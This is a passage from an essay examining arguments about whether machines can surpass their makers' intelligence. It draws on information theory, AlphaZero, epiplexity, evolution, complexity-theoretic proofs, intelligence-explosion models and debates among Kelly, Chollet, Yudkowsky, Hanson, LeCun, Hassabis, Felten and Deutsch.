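where I(X; W), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which X reduces uncertainty about W. In other words, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. For example, software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but it cannot recover a digit that left no trace in the image. If it prints a clear digit there, it has guessed. The inequality also covers processing that uses random numbers, which is the exact form of Bigelow's point.

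The second result concerns algorithmic information. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any program f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. So the output of a program has at most slightly more algorithmic information than the program and its input together. A billion digits of π look random and fill a large file, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their complexity is tiny.

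AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, shows how strong this objection is. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Finzi and colleagues point out that the finished system takes up megabytes and plays at a superhuman level, while the rules and the learning procedure are both simple to describe. If its random numbers came from an ordinary generator with a short starting key, anyone with the rules, the procedure and the key could reproduce the same megabytes, so they would contain hardly any more algorithmic information than the makers' short description.

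Ashby's answer does not help much here, because AlphaZero's whole environment was chess, and its makers supplied the rules. By this measure, it can almost be proved that AlphaZero has only what they put in.

### Why the theorem does not limit skill

A rule for perfect chess also takes only a few lines. If a game is over, give the position a value of 1 when the player to move has won, 0 for a draw and −1 when he has lost. Give every other position p the value

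v(p) = the largest value of −v(p′)

where p′ runs over all the positions that the player can reach in one move. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A perfect player always makes the move with the largest value. The calculation comes to an end because the rules of chess can force every game to end.

A beginner who has just learned the rules could write this program. A perfect player therefore contains barely more algorithmic information than a description of the rules, and a very weak player could build one without violating the theorem. The beginner lacks the computation needed to play perfectly. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that a typical chess game could go about 10^120 ways. A machine that checked a million of them each second would take about 3 × 10^106 years to check them all.

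Wiener thought that a complete analysis of this kind was impossible even for checkers. In 2007, after many years of computing, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The rules of checkers had not changed since Wiener wrote, but computers had become much faster, and Schaeffer's team had found ways to avoid checking every position.

The data-processing inequality sets no useful limit on chess skill either. The rules determine which moves are best, so someone with unlimited time to think could work them out and would gain zero bits of information about them from any number of games. Real players have limited time, so they have a great deal to learn.

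The inequality does limit a machine when the facts it needs do not follow from what it already has. For example, a machine cannot work out what a particular patient is allergic to from the rules of chess. It has to run a test or consult a record. Ashby's answer works well in such cases, because the new information comes from the environment and the designer need not have had it.

So a trained machine's skill can come from information about the world and from computation, as well as from its makers' own skill. AlphaZero depended on computation, which did for it roughly what coal did for Ashby's stoker. Its makers wrote a short program that carried out far more calculation than they could have done in their lifetimes.

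### Learners with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues think that the two standard results mislead people because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for observers whose power is limited. It considers only programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T. Each program P has a total cost in bits, which is its own length |P| plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions, E[log2 1/P(X)]. The program with the lowest total is P*, and

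S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can find. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks like noise.

A fixed procedure can increase both quantities. For example, a good random-number generator stretches a short key into a long string of digits. This adds almost no algorithmic information, but nearly every digit is unpredictable to an observer who lacks the key and the time to search for it. (The proof assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, though modern cryptography relies on it.)

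Adding noise does not make a machine more skilled, but computation may also add structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets the new colour of each cell from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The model trained on rule 15 quickly learned a simple pattern. Rule 30 produced output that the model could not predict at all. Rule 54 produced a mixture of noise and structure, and the model kept improving with more training. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 gave the model much to learn.

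Another experiment shows that a learner can need an ability that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, and hid part of the table from the model. The program that generated the sequences only had to look up the probabilities, but the model had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its error fell to about the level that theory predicts for a learner that does this. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. They argue that the result undermines a common argument that language models cannot surpass the people whose writing they learn from.

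These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a learner can contain no more structure than the process behind its data. They do not show a machine becoming more intelligent than its makers. The researchers could have written the estimating procedure themselves, and they say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has found, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

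### Evolution

Human evolution is also a counterexample to the causal principle. Human intelligence arose by natural selection, in which organisms vary and those that survive leave more offspring. This process has no intelligence, so it could not have produced people if a maker had to be at least as intelligent as what it makes.

Ashby said that he could equally well have compared his amplifier to evolution as to an engine, because the two kinds of selection have "the closest formal similarity". In a textbook passage quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he described how genes provide a mechanism that adapts to whatever environment acts on it. A child can therefore learn chess even though no gene contains an opening and natural selection never favoured anyone for playing chess well.

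*humans can't play chess*, a satirical web page by someone who wrote a learning chess program for a PhD, mocks the view that computers do not really play. It says that evolution designed clever learning algorithms that sometimes play surprisingly well, but that this "reflects nothing on human achievement". The joke makes a fair argument that if a program's victories belong to its programmer, a grandmaster's should belong to evolution. Samuel would have answered that grandmasters have a will and programs do not. That may be a reason to give the grandmaster more credit, but it doesn't affect who plays better.

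A defender of the principle could say that God gave people their intelligence, as Descartes believed. This is consistent, but it makes the principle depend on a religious claim that most biologists would leave out when explaining evolution. Or the defender could count the whole environment, and billions of years of births and deaths, as part of the cause. Descartes argued the same way about the flies, and the argument has the same drawback here. If the environment counts as part of what produced human intelligence, it should also count as part of what produces a machine's.

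Evolution is evidence that intelligence can come from something less intelligent. It is weaker evidence that people can bring this about in a reasonable time, because evolution needed an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Turing hoped that building a child machine would be faster. He pointed out that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, while evolution has to wait for a helpful mutation.

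## The view that makers cannot design a mind better than their own

An engineer with weak arms can design a powerful crane because the work takes no strength. Designing a mind, however, takes intelligence, the ability the design has to surpass. People who hold this view think the comparison between strength and intelligence fails for this reason. They can accept that a machine's intelligence might come from data or computation and still doubt that any maker could work out how to build a machine that uses them better than the maker does.

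The difference does not prove the view by itself, because people often use an ability to make something that exceeds it. A lens grinder uses his eyes to make a telescope, which shows him moons he could not see without it. The clockmakers whose lathes Wiener described started with the precision of their own hands, and later toolmakers far exceeded it. Supporters of the view therefore still need to explain why a mind should be harder to surpass than an eye or a hand.

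### Frogs and thresholds

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, suggested a reason for this view in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, where "up-creation" means making something greater than its maker. A frog has some intelligence, he wrote, but not enough to invent a program that could guide a frog-like head to catch flies, let alone play chess. Even a chimpanzee probably has too little. Kelly inferred that creating a superior mind takes a minimum level of intelligence. He thought people assume without proof that humans collectively have enough, because they can vaguely imagine a greater mind and mistake this for being able to make one.

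Kelly also described an optimistic alternative, in which humans may already have crossed the threshold and can make a better mind, which can make a better one still, until every possible mind is within reach. He called this hope an act of faith.

He was right that nobody has proved where the threshold lies. But the frog is weaker evidence than it looks, since a frog can't design a crane or a wheelbarrow either. Its failure may show only that frogs can't engineer anything, which leaves open whether there is a second, higher threshold for designing minds.

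Kelly's survey of the evidence is also out of date. The only promising result he found was Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he discounted it. A brilliant move had rattled Kasparov, who was certain that a human player was behind it, and Kelly concluded that an intelligence very much like a human's had beaten Kasparov. But he also pointed out that a program has to play better than any of its programmers to beat the champion.

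The mathematician John von Neumann had described a similar threshold in the late 1940s, for automata (self-operating machines) that build other automata. In lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, as well as the equipment to follow that description, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than the last. Von Neumann argued that this is true only below a critical level of complexity, and that automata above it can build others more complex than themselves.

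His design had one unit that builds any machine from a description, another that copies the description, and a third that controls the other two and puts the copy into the new machine. If the description covers these three units, the machine reproduces itself. If it also covers a further device F, the offspring has everything its parent had, and F as well.

Von Neumann's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that something is always lost when one thing makes another. But the parent machine already carried a description of F and did not work out what F should be. A fully automatic factory could build a larger copy of itself without designing anything, so von Neumann's threshold for construction is different from Kelly's threshold for design.

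### One brain and billions

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that no single human could design an intelligence in one lifetime. He reasoned that if anyone could, one of the billions of people who have lived would already have done it. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of the essay, replied that the same argument would apply equally to any unsolved problem. In 1900, for instance, it would have implied that nobody could build a powered aeroplane. Chollet could answer that the Wright brothers relied on a century of other people's work on gliders and engines. This dependence on others is the more serious part of his case.

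*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length. In the quoted passages, Chollet says that civilisation might eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single human, with books, computers, mathematics and science contributing more than anyone's brain. But he says that such a machine could not develop one greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". So he could accept the conclusion of the argument from strength, as long as the maker is a whole civilisation and the machine only has to surpass one person.

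Yudkowsky thought that Chollet's denial depended on a general rule that when civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. He offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and taught itself in three days to play far better than any human, although people had been accumulating knowledge of the game for centuries. He also cited a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who worked together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He argued that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow, so a machine might not need a thousand times one brain's computing power to beat a thousand brains.

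These examples refute the general rule, but they are less useful as a guide to AI research. A Go program can determine who won each finished game with almost no time or computation. An AI researcher may have to train a new system for weeks to learn whether an idea works. And a crowd of chess players has to agree on one move at a time, while researchers can divide a problem and work on the parts separately.

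Yudkowsky accepted that experiments would limit the gain from faster thinking. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, he said, progress might be only 50 times as fast. Chollet held that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which would make the gain very small. Neither had measurements to go on. Thinking faster would probably make some difference, but how much depends mostly on how long researchers would have to wait for experiments.

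### Dr Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the most formal version of the view in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For example, if the time doubles with each binary digit added to the input, ten more digits multiply it by about a thousand.

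Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the things people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

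Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a human might show in s. The fraction on the right is the score of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. So Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance, and her method does not have to succeed every time.

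The proof is by contradiction and relies on a result that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. In Hirahara's problem, the solver is given strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to decide which. Hirahara proved that no fast method can solve this problem, under assumptions most computer scientists accept. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the labelled strings, test the program it produces on new ones, and see whether it beat chance. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so her method cannot exist.

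Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, even if it looks impressive.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in the proof. D stands for human behaviour in the statement of the problem, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Ingenia's method might learn well from human behaviour but fail on Hirahara's strings. It would then not solve Hirahara's problem, and there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable, when it is plainly easy.

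A defender might try to repair the proof by noting that people with pencil and paper can follow almost any procedure, including ones that are very hard to learn from their results. Guerzhoy replies that the data could include the steps people write down, which may make learning easier. Any repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some kinds of data. Some networks, for example, are especially easy to train on photographs. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable.

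Guerzhoy (2026) also argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing creatures with human language is intractable, then either evolution had an almost impossible stroke of luck or many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are easy. But intractability concerns how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger, and evolution only had to succeed at one size. The same caution applies to van Rooij and colleagues' forecast, because a theorem about growth does not establish what can be done at any particular size within a few decades.

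Even a sound proof would not refute the argument from strength, because the theorem concerns machines that behave like people. Deep Blue had to choose better moves than its programmers would have chosen, so it did not need to imitate them.

### Making a mind without understanding it

The main answer to this view is that makers don't have to work out what each part of a mind will do, the way an engineer does when designing a crane. Training finds values for a model's parameters that work, usually without anyone understanding why. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame use AlphaZero, which was trained, to answer the claim that nothing can make a machine more intelligent than itself. Parents, too, sometimes have children much cleverer than they are without needing a theory of the brain.

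Machines also have many makers. No one person designed all of AlphaZero's chips, programming languages and learning methods, and probably no one understands all of them in detail. Each engineer had to improve only one part, and could start from what others had written down. Even if Chollet is right that one brain could never design a better one, a large group can still do it if its members' work adds up over time.

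In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explained why makers might not stop at their own level of intelligence. He called a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously extendible, since parents cannot get a cleverer child just by doing more of the same. Programming and training seem to be extendible, because programmers can improve almost any program, and people who have trained one system can usually refine the procedure and train the next one for longer. So if people reach human-level machine intelligence by an extendible method, they can probably surpass it by extending that method, with no new insight into what a better mind would be like.

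The University of Notre Dame notes give another example, in which engineers copy a human brain in a computer and then add speed and memory. The resulting mind would certainly be faster and have a better memory, but it is less clear whether it would also reason better.

Chalmers's argument puts the burden of proof on those who expect a machine to stop at its makers' level. A training procedure contains no term for how clever its makers are, so they should explain what would stop it. One fairly good explanation, for some tasks, is that people who have to judge each answer may fail to recognise one that is better than their own, and training can't reward what the judges miss. This supports the view for those tasks, but not for tasks that meet Ashby's requirement of a test the machine can apply, such as a game result or a proof checker.

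### When the machine is the designer

A strong crane can lift the parts of a bigger crane, but its strength does not help anyone to design one, whereas an intelligent machine might help to design its successor. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, made this argument about intelligent machines in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

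Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* compares two views of this loop. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that a machine which improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving". The software engineer Ramez Naam found this less radical than it sounds, because people already use their latest technology to build the next generation. Naam is right that the loop is old, but until recently people had to supply nearly all the ideas in it, whereas Good's machine would supply them itself.

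Good's argument does not resolve Chollet's concern. A machine that is better at design than any one person might still be worse than the thousands of people who built it, and so unable to improve on their work. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, if the copies worked together well.

There is also a question of how far the process would go. Let d(x) be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence x can produce. An explosion requires d(x) to stay well above x at every level the machines reach, and it isn't enough that cleverer designers make cleverer machines. Suppose that people are at 100 and d(x) = 60 + x/2. They can build a machine at 110, which can build one at 115, which can build one at 117.5, but no machine in the series ever reaches 120. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accordingly identifies the returns on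 cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. (Chollet complains, in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. The function d certainly does, since it treats intelligence as a single number.)

Chalmers's best-known example assumes generous returns. Each machine takes two years of its own time to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. In calendar time, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which add up to 4 years. The University of Notre Dame notes use a starting IQ of 150, purely for illustration, which rises to 220 after three years and nine months. On these assumptions, the machines' intelligence grows without limit within the four years.

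The result depends heavily on each step being no harder than the last. If each generation needs r times as much thinking as the one before, the total time is 4/(2 − r) years for any r below 2, or 8 years if r is 1.5. If r is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and the machines improve by a steady 10 per cent every two years. Nobody knows the value of r, or whether it would stay constant.

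The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their human creators. The argument from strength requires only that a machine be one step more intelligent than its makers, even if the next step took a century.

A machine could also take over part of the research long before it could do all of it, and research might then speed up only a little. Suppose the tasks had to be done one after another, and a model instantly did those that had taken people a quarter of the total time. The other three quarters would take as long as before, so research would go only about a third faster. This estimate leaves out any speedup the model might bring to the work that people still lead.

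## The view that intelligence is not one quantity

People who hold this view think intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so a machine may be better than its makers at some and worse at others. They deny that a single number can give the amount of intelligence, as it can for the power of an engine. Some of them conclude that "more intelligent than its makers" has no clear meaning.

### Kelly's animals

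Kevin Kelly, who doubted that people could design a superior mind, argued in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not one quantity. He complained that technical people picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end, and a machine that will soon be louder still. He compared this to the old ladder of nature, which ranked fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. Kelly called the ladder unscientific because every living species, including the cockroach, comes from an equally long line of successful ancestors.

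Kelly wrote that if intelligence had a single dimension, scientists should be able to rank animals such as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a dolphin from least to most intelligent. No one has a measurement that does this. He also claimed that a squirrel can remember for years exactly where several thousand acorns are, far beyond what people can do. This probably overstates squirrels' memory, since they also find buried nuts by smell. But Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of pine seeds and finds them months later, supports his point just as well.

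The lack of a measure for intelligence is weak evidence that it is not one quantity, because temperature was a single quantity before anyone had a thermometer. Kelly admitted that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence. The comparison between squirrels and people is better evidence, because if squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns and people are better at algebra, no single ranking can describe both facts.

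Kelly also used the comparison with physical strength to argue against the people who rely on it. After 200 years of industry, he wrote, machines as a class can beat any individual at running, lifting or precise cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. A bulldozer, for example, cannot climb a ladder or thread a needle. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with machines exceeding people in many kinds of thinking but no single machine exceeding them in all.

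This view weakens the argument from strength more than the animal examples do. The argument compares strength, a single physical ability, with intelligence, a whole range of mental ones. Lifting is more like arithmetic, which everyone agrees machines do better than people. A physical equivalent of intelligence would be skill at everything a body can do, and no machine has ever come close to that. Taken strictly, the comparison with physical abilities is therefore a reason to expect many superhuman tools but no superhuman mind.

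However, software may turn out differently. Kelly explained the lack of an all-round machine by trade-offs. He thought a general-purpose mind would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs fairly well but none very well. In physical machines, trade-offs arise largely because the parts get in each other's way. The weight that helps a bulldozer push, for example, would stop it from climbing a ladder. Programs interfere with each other much less, and a computer can store a chess program and a tax program without making either worse. Trade-offs return when programs compete for memory or time, or when a single trained network has to do every task. Even so, one language model can now translate, write programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, which makes it much closer to a general-purpose machine than anything Kelly had seen when he was writing.

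He preferred to call future machines different from people rather than smarter. His example was the aeroplane, whose fixed wings and propellers have no equivalent in nature. But an aeroplane is also faster than any bird, so a machine can be both different and better.

### Hanson's "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson expressed a similar view as a joke in his blog post "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), quoted in Hanania's 2023 interview with him, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Hanson imagines that somebody discovers a grand unified theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, his work habits and the theory itself, which then helps him improve everything else. Soon he is running better businesses, winning elections or commanding a better army. He may end up ruling the world, so it seems very important that he be a nice person.

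Hanson mocked the idea of an intelligence explosion by comparing "intelligence" to "better", a word that covers many unrelated advantages. What makes a cup of tea better, for example, does not make a mayor better. He suspects that "intelligence" also covers many unrelated advantages.

In the interview, he explained this by asking which abstract words correspond to a knob that someone could turn. No knob makes the world nicer, because "nice" describes people's reactions to the world. If intelligence simply means the ability to do many kinds of mental task, then Walmart is intelligent, since it has a huge number of capable employees, and the United States is more intelligent still. But intelligence is then a measure of general capacity, much like wealth, and a firm cannot make itself rich just by wanting to.

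Firms get rich in countless ways, yet accountants can usually tell which of two firms is richer, so the comparison with wealth is weak support for the claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless. Hanson himself does not make that claim. He told Hanania that any ordinary corporation is "a superintelligence of sorts", because it is much more capable than any individual human. So his argument is mainly about how fast machines could improve. If intelligence has no common mechanism, a machine has to improve at each kind of task separately, which would probably be slow, but it could still surpass its makers eventually.

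Hanson doubts that there is a powerful common mechanism, because most useful knowledge is specific. He credits this observation to Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher. The manager of a coal-fired power station needs some thermodynamics, which applies almost everywhere, but also needs to know where the pipes come in and when each member of staff can work. A discovery about intelligence in general would be valuable because it would apply so widely, but Hanson argues that people make few discoveries of that kind.

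Hanania objected that a human is plainly more intelligent than an ant. Hanson replied that people who are good at one mental task do tend to be good at others, but that this needs an explanation, possibly faster or bigger brains. He had suggested another explanation in his book *The Age of Em*. If each task uses many distinct brain modules, two tasks will often share some of them, so people who score well on one will tend to score well on the other, even if no single ability underlies both. Muehlhauser reprints the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites in it support his claims much less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed.

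Critics answered Hanson in the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and one called his post a straw man. This critic argued that "betterness" is not even a concept, because no mechanism could improve tea, cars and girlfriends alike. He thought it reasonable, though, to expect a mechanism that supports all kinds of intelligent behaviour and that engineers could improve. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence pretty much is a theory of betterness. He allowed that such theories can exist, but thought them unlikely to add great power.

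The critic was right that the joke proves nothing by itself, since one word can name a collection of different things while another names something real. But he offered no mechanism. The most plausible candidate is learning to predict from experience, which helps with chess, medicine and mending pipes. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that engineers could manage without a theory. If a mind ran on a computer, the commenter said, they could proceed by trial and error, adding artificial neurons and checking whether it solved mazes better.

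Events since 2011 mostly favour the critics. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander recalls that sophisticated researchers used to ridicule the belief in "intelligence", comparing it to the belief that a car will run if it has enough horsepower, without any thought for pistons or spark plugs. OpenAI then trained larger and larger networks on more and more text, and GPT-4 beat GPT-2 on both the verbal and the mathematical parts of a college entrance test. Size and data together look much like the knob that Hanson doubted. However, turning it takes a lot of money and equipment, so his doubts about a sudden explosion have held up better than his doubts about a common mechanism.

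### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public again in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His main example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

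Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is usually defined as the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies (roughly, that no learning method is best for every problem). But he held that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could have invented chess.

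Hassabis and LeCun disagree mainly about whether to count the time a task takes when judging what people can do. With enough paper, a person could carry out a chess program by hand and choose the same moves. But if the program examines a million positions a second and the person examines one a minute, one second of the program's work will take the person nearly two years without sleep. Hassabis still counts this as something people can do, while LeCun does not. Kelly had already taken LeCun's side in The Technium, where he wrote that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores limits on time and memory.

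LeCun's standard is the sensible one for judging who is better at chess, because a player who needs two years to do a second's analysis is not a good player. But Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess still has some force, since beating a grandmaster is no evidence that a program could have invented the game.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors gave a fuller answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and argue that in any case, with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult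 to write a program that plays much better. People also fail to notice abilities they lack altogether, such as finding their way by echoes as bats do.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as the goal for AI research, in place of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that often means a machine able to do whatever people can do. A system has superhuman adaptable intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. The researchers measure it by how fast the system learns new skills, because a checklist of skills would never be complete.

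Someone can deny that general intelligence exists and still expect machines to surpass people. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains, including science", although he thinks no intelligence can ever be completely general. Human specialisation supports his view, because it leaves people bad at many things a machine could do well. He points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He compares machines with people one domain at a time, which does not require a single scale of intelligence.

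Measuring the speed of learning does not produce a single scale either. A system might learn a new language faster than a person but learn to tie a shoelace more slowly, so its speed of learning is a list of numbers, one for each task. To combine them, someone has to decide how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks but leave "utility" undefined, and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. That may be true of their case for specialisation, but the choice would matter a great deal to anyone judging which of two systems was more intelligent overall.

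The paper argues that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should go to separate AI systems, because a system with limited resources does best when it uses them on one task. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress because its makers designed and trained it for that task. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, if the tasks require conflicting changes to its adjustable numbers.

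This is Kelly's point about trade-offs with better evidence, and it has the same gap. It compares a generalist machine with a specialist one, whereas the argument from strength compares a machine with people, who have to do everything with one brain. A chess program on a phone may be much weaker than the best chess program and still beat Carlsen. Besides, Goldfeder and colleagues accept that engineers can combine specialists into a larger system, and that some models already send each query to a suitable component. To a user, such a system would be one machine that does many things well.

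### Felten's centre fielder

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He wrote that Kelly could be right on every point and superintelligence could still exist, since it would only have to outperform people, not be humanlike or unlimited. He did not take a side on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, and thought the answer might be different for machines. But he rejected the claim that "smarter than humans" would be meaningless if there were many dimensions.

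Felten's example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and so vastly better at the job. A manager could count throwing as ten times more important than hitting, or the other way round, and would still choose the professional.

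In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes a similar point about strength, which in people is also a bundle of abilities. He says the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning that Tyson would beat her at lifting, wrestling, gripping and so on. But whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, if one is the better boxer and the other can lift more. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander grants that "strength" would be a worthless concept if the abilities were unrelated. If they are related, a word like this can be useful even though it does not settle close cases.

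A reader of Felten's post objected that people know pretty well which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively, but have no comparable knowledge or measures for intelligence. This objection is serious because the result depends on which abilities are on the list. If the list includes remembering where thousands of acorns are, and Kelly is right about squirrels, then people are not better than squirrels at everything on it. Most people would remove that ability from the list rather than give up the belief that they are more intelligent than squirrels. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to choose which abilities count, so much of Kelly's case still holds.

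Felten's reply also leaves open whether any machine will be better than people on every dimension. A single exception would prevent it. Another commenter was sure that machines would never acquire emotional intelligence, whatever other abilities they gained. Felten thought machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually. He allowed that researchers might one day find a single capability that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Otherwise, he expected machines to overtake people gradually, on more and more dimensions, with no particular moment at which they became more intelligent.

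## The view that no mind can be higher in kind than the human mind

No amount of teaching would enable a chimpanzee to understand quantum theory. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains in the same way, and that other intelligent beings might grasp them. If so, a machine might one day surpass its makers in understanding roughly as people surpass chimpanzees.

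Two arguments lead people to deny that a machine can be more intelligent than the people who made it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that the human mind is a computation and that no other mind can be higher in kind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that the human mind is not a computation, so no computer can do everything it does.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and went through it again in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. In steps, it goes like this:

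1. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is a general-purpose computer.
3. So the hardware of another mind can be better than a brain only in speed and memory.
4. People can add to their own speed and memory, with pencil and paper, computers or eventually implants.
5. People can create and understand any explanation that any other mind can.
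6. So another mind's only other advantage is what it has learned, and people can learn that too.

The first step builds on a result that Turing published in 1936. He described a universal machine U, which reads a description p of any other computing machine, together with that machine's input x, and then produces the same output:

U(p, x) = M_p(x)

Deutsch regards universality as a fact about physics as well as mathematics. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that a program on a general-purpose computer could imitate, to any level of detail, whatever the laws of physics require objects to do. In *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he told the investor Naval that aliens could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, "but that's it".

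Rees could reply that the aliens might have special hardware for concepts people lack. In the interview, Deutsch answered this objection with the example of someone born without the part of the brain that love requires. He argued that this part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and adjusted the chemicals could replace it. The same would be true of a part needed to understand some physics beyond quantum theory.

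This is a good answer if brains work by ordinary physical processes. But a person who needs a new piece of brain to understand something does not understand it now, and somebody would first have to work out what the new piece should do.

### What more speed amounts to

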